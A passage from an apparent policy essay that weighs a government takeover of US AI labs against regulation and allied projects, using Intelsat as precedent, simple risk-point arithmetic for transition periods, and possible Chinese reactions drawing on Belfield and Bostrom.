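Expiry dates may help less than they seem to. Congress wrote one into the DPA and has extended the law many times since the Korean War. Intelsat is a more encouraging example. Its founders agreed temporary terms in 1964 and committed the US to renegotiating them later. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, the US could hold no more than 40% of the votes. It had to accept this limit because the other members had votes and had joined on the condition that the terms would be renegotiated. An AI project might be easier to reverse if allies or companies kept their own staff, chips and legal rights.

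Government stakes are fairly easy to undo because the government can sell its shares. A merger of the labs is harder to undo, since the old companies may have lost their customers and researchers by the time anyone tries to restore them. Private leadership can also become irreversible. A company can publish model weights that nobody can recall, or become so powerful that its own government can no longer take it over. Regulation keeps the most choices open if the regulator can stop a company before it does either.

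### How long a transfer takes

A takeover could be dangerous for a year or two even if it eventually made AI safer, because officials would be setting up new rules while the old ones stopped working. Suppose the scores in the table cover ten years and only the state project would have oversight. The companies would create 1.1 points of risk a year, and the finished state project would create 0.6. If the transfer takes two years and raises the yearly risk to 1.65 during that time, the total is 2 × 1.65 + 8 × 0.6 = 8.1 points, which is still less than the 11 points from leaving the companies in charge.

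If most of the danger falls within the next three years, the companies would create less risk than a government takeover (3.3 points compared with 3.9). With these numbers, a takeover reduces risk overall only if the dangerous period lasts longer than about 4.2 years. Someone who expects superintelligence soon therefore has less reason to start a long reorganisation, unless the government can keep the labs working safely while it takes control.

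Intelsat reached a temporary agreement about two years after the 1962 American law that started the process, and its permanent agreement took effect in 1973. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the frontier would gain 28 points on the ECI in two years, more than the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. An international project would have to start with a small group and simple terms, as Intelsat did, or the companies would build the important models before it opened.

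Regulation can be faster because it leaves the labs in private hands, but it also depends on trained staff. OpenAI itself wants CAISI to build up its expertise before any evaluation becomes mandatory. Until then, OpenAI's blueprint would leave companies under little more oversight than they have now.

### How a rival might react

The table does not include the risk points that a hostile Chinese reaction to a state takeover of the American labs would add. If only the state project has oversight, the takeover is still safer as long as that reaction adds fewer than 5 points. If the companies are under oversight too, even one extra point makes them the safer choice.

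The form of the project affects how strongly rivals react. Belfield expects an allied project to look less threatening than a purely American one, because several governments would debate it in public and the partners could object to aggressive uses. But Chinese officials might see an alliance that controls nearly all advanced chips as more dangerous than the United States alone. Belfield also imagines later agreements with rival states, which would have to offer those states something worth more than their own projects.

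Bostrom would offer rivals shares in the leading company. A Chinese investor who owned part of an American leader would profit if it won, and so might be less inclined to sabotage it. But profits would not protect China if the US government used the company's models for military purposes, and Bostrom accepts that rivals would continue their own projects for now. He suggests they might stop if a race became obviously suicidal, or if the American lead became too large to challenge. China is about six months behind, so the American lead is still far from that large.

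China might also react strongly without a takeover. Its officials may see little difference between a national project and private labs that work for American intelligence agencies, so regulated companies should also get some points for this risk. The comparison should include only the difference between the two reactions. An adviser could ask China specialists what Beijing would do only after a merger, and how soon American officials would notice.
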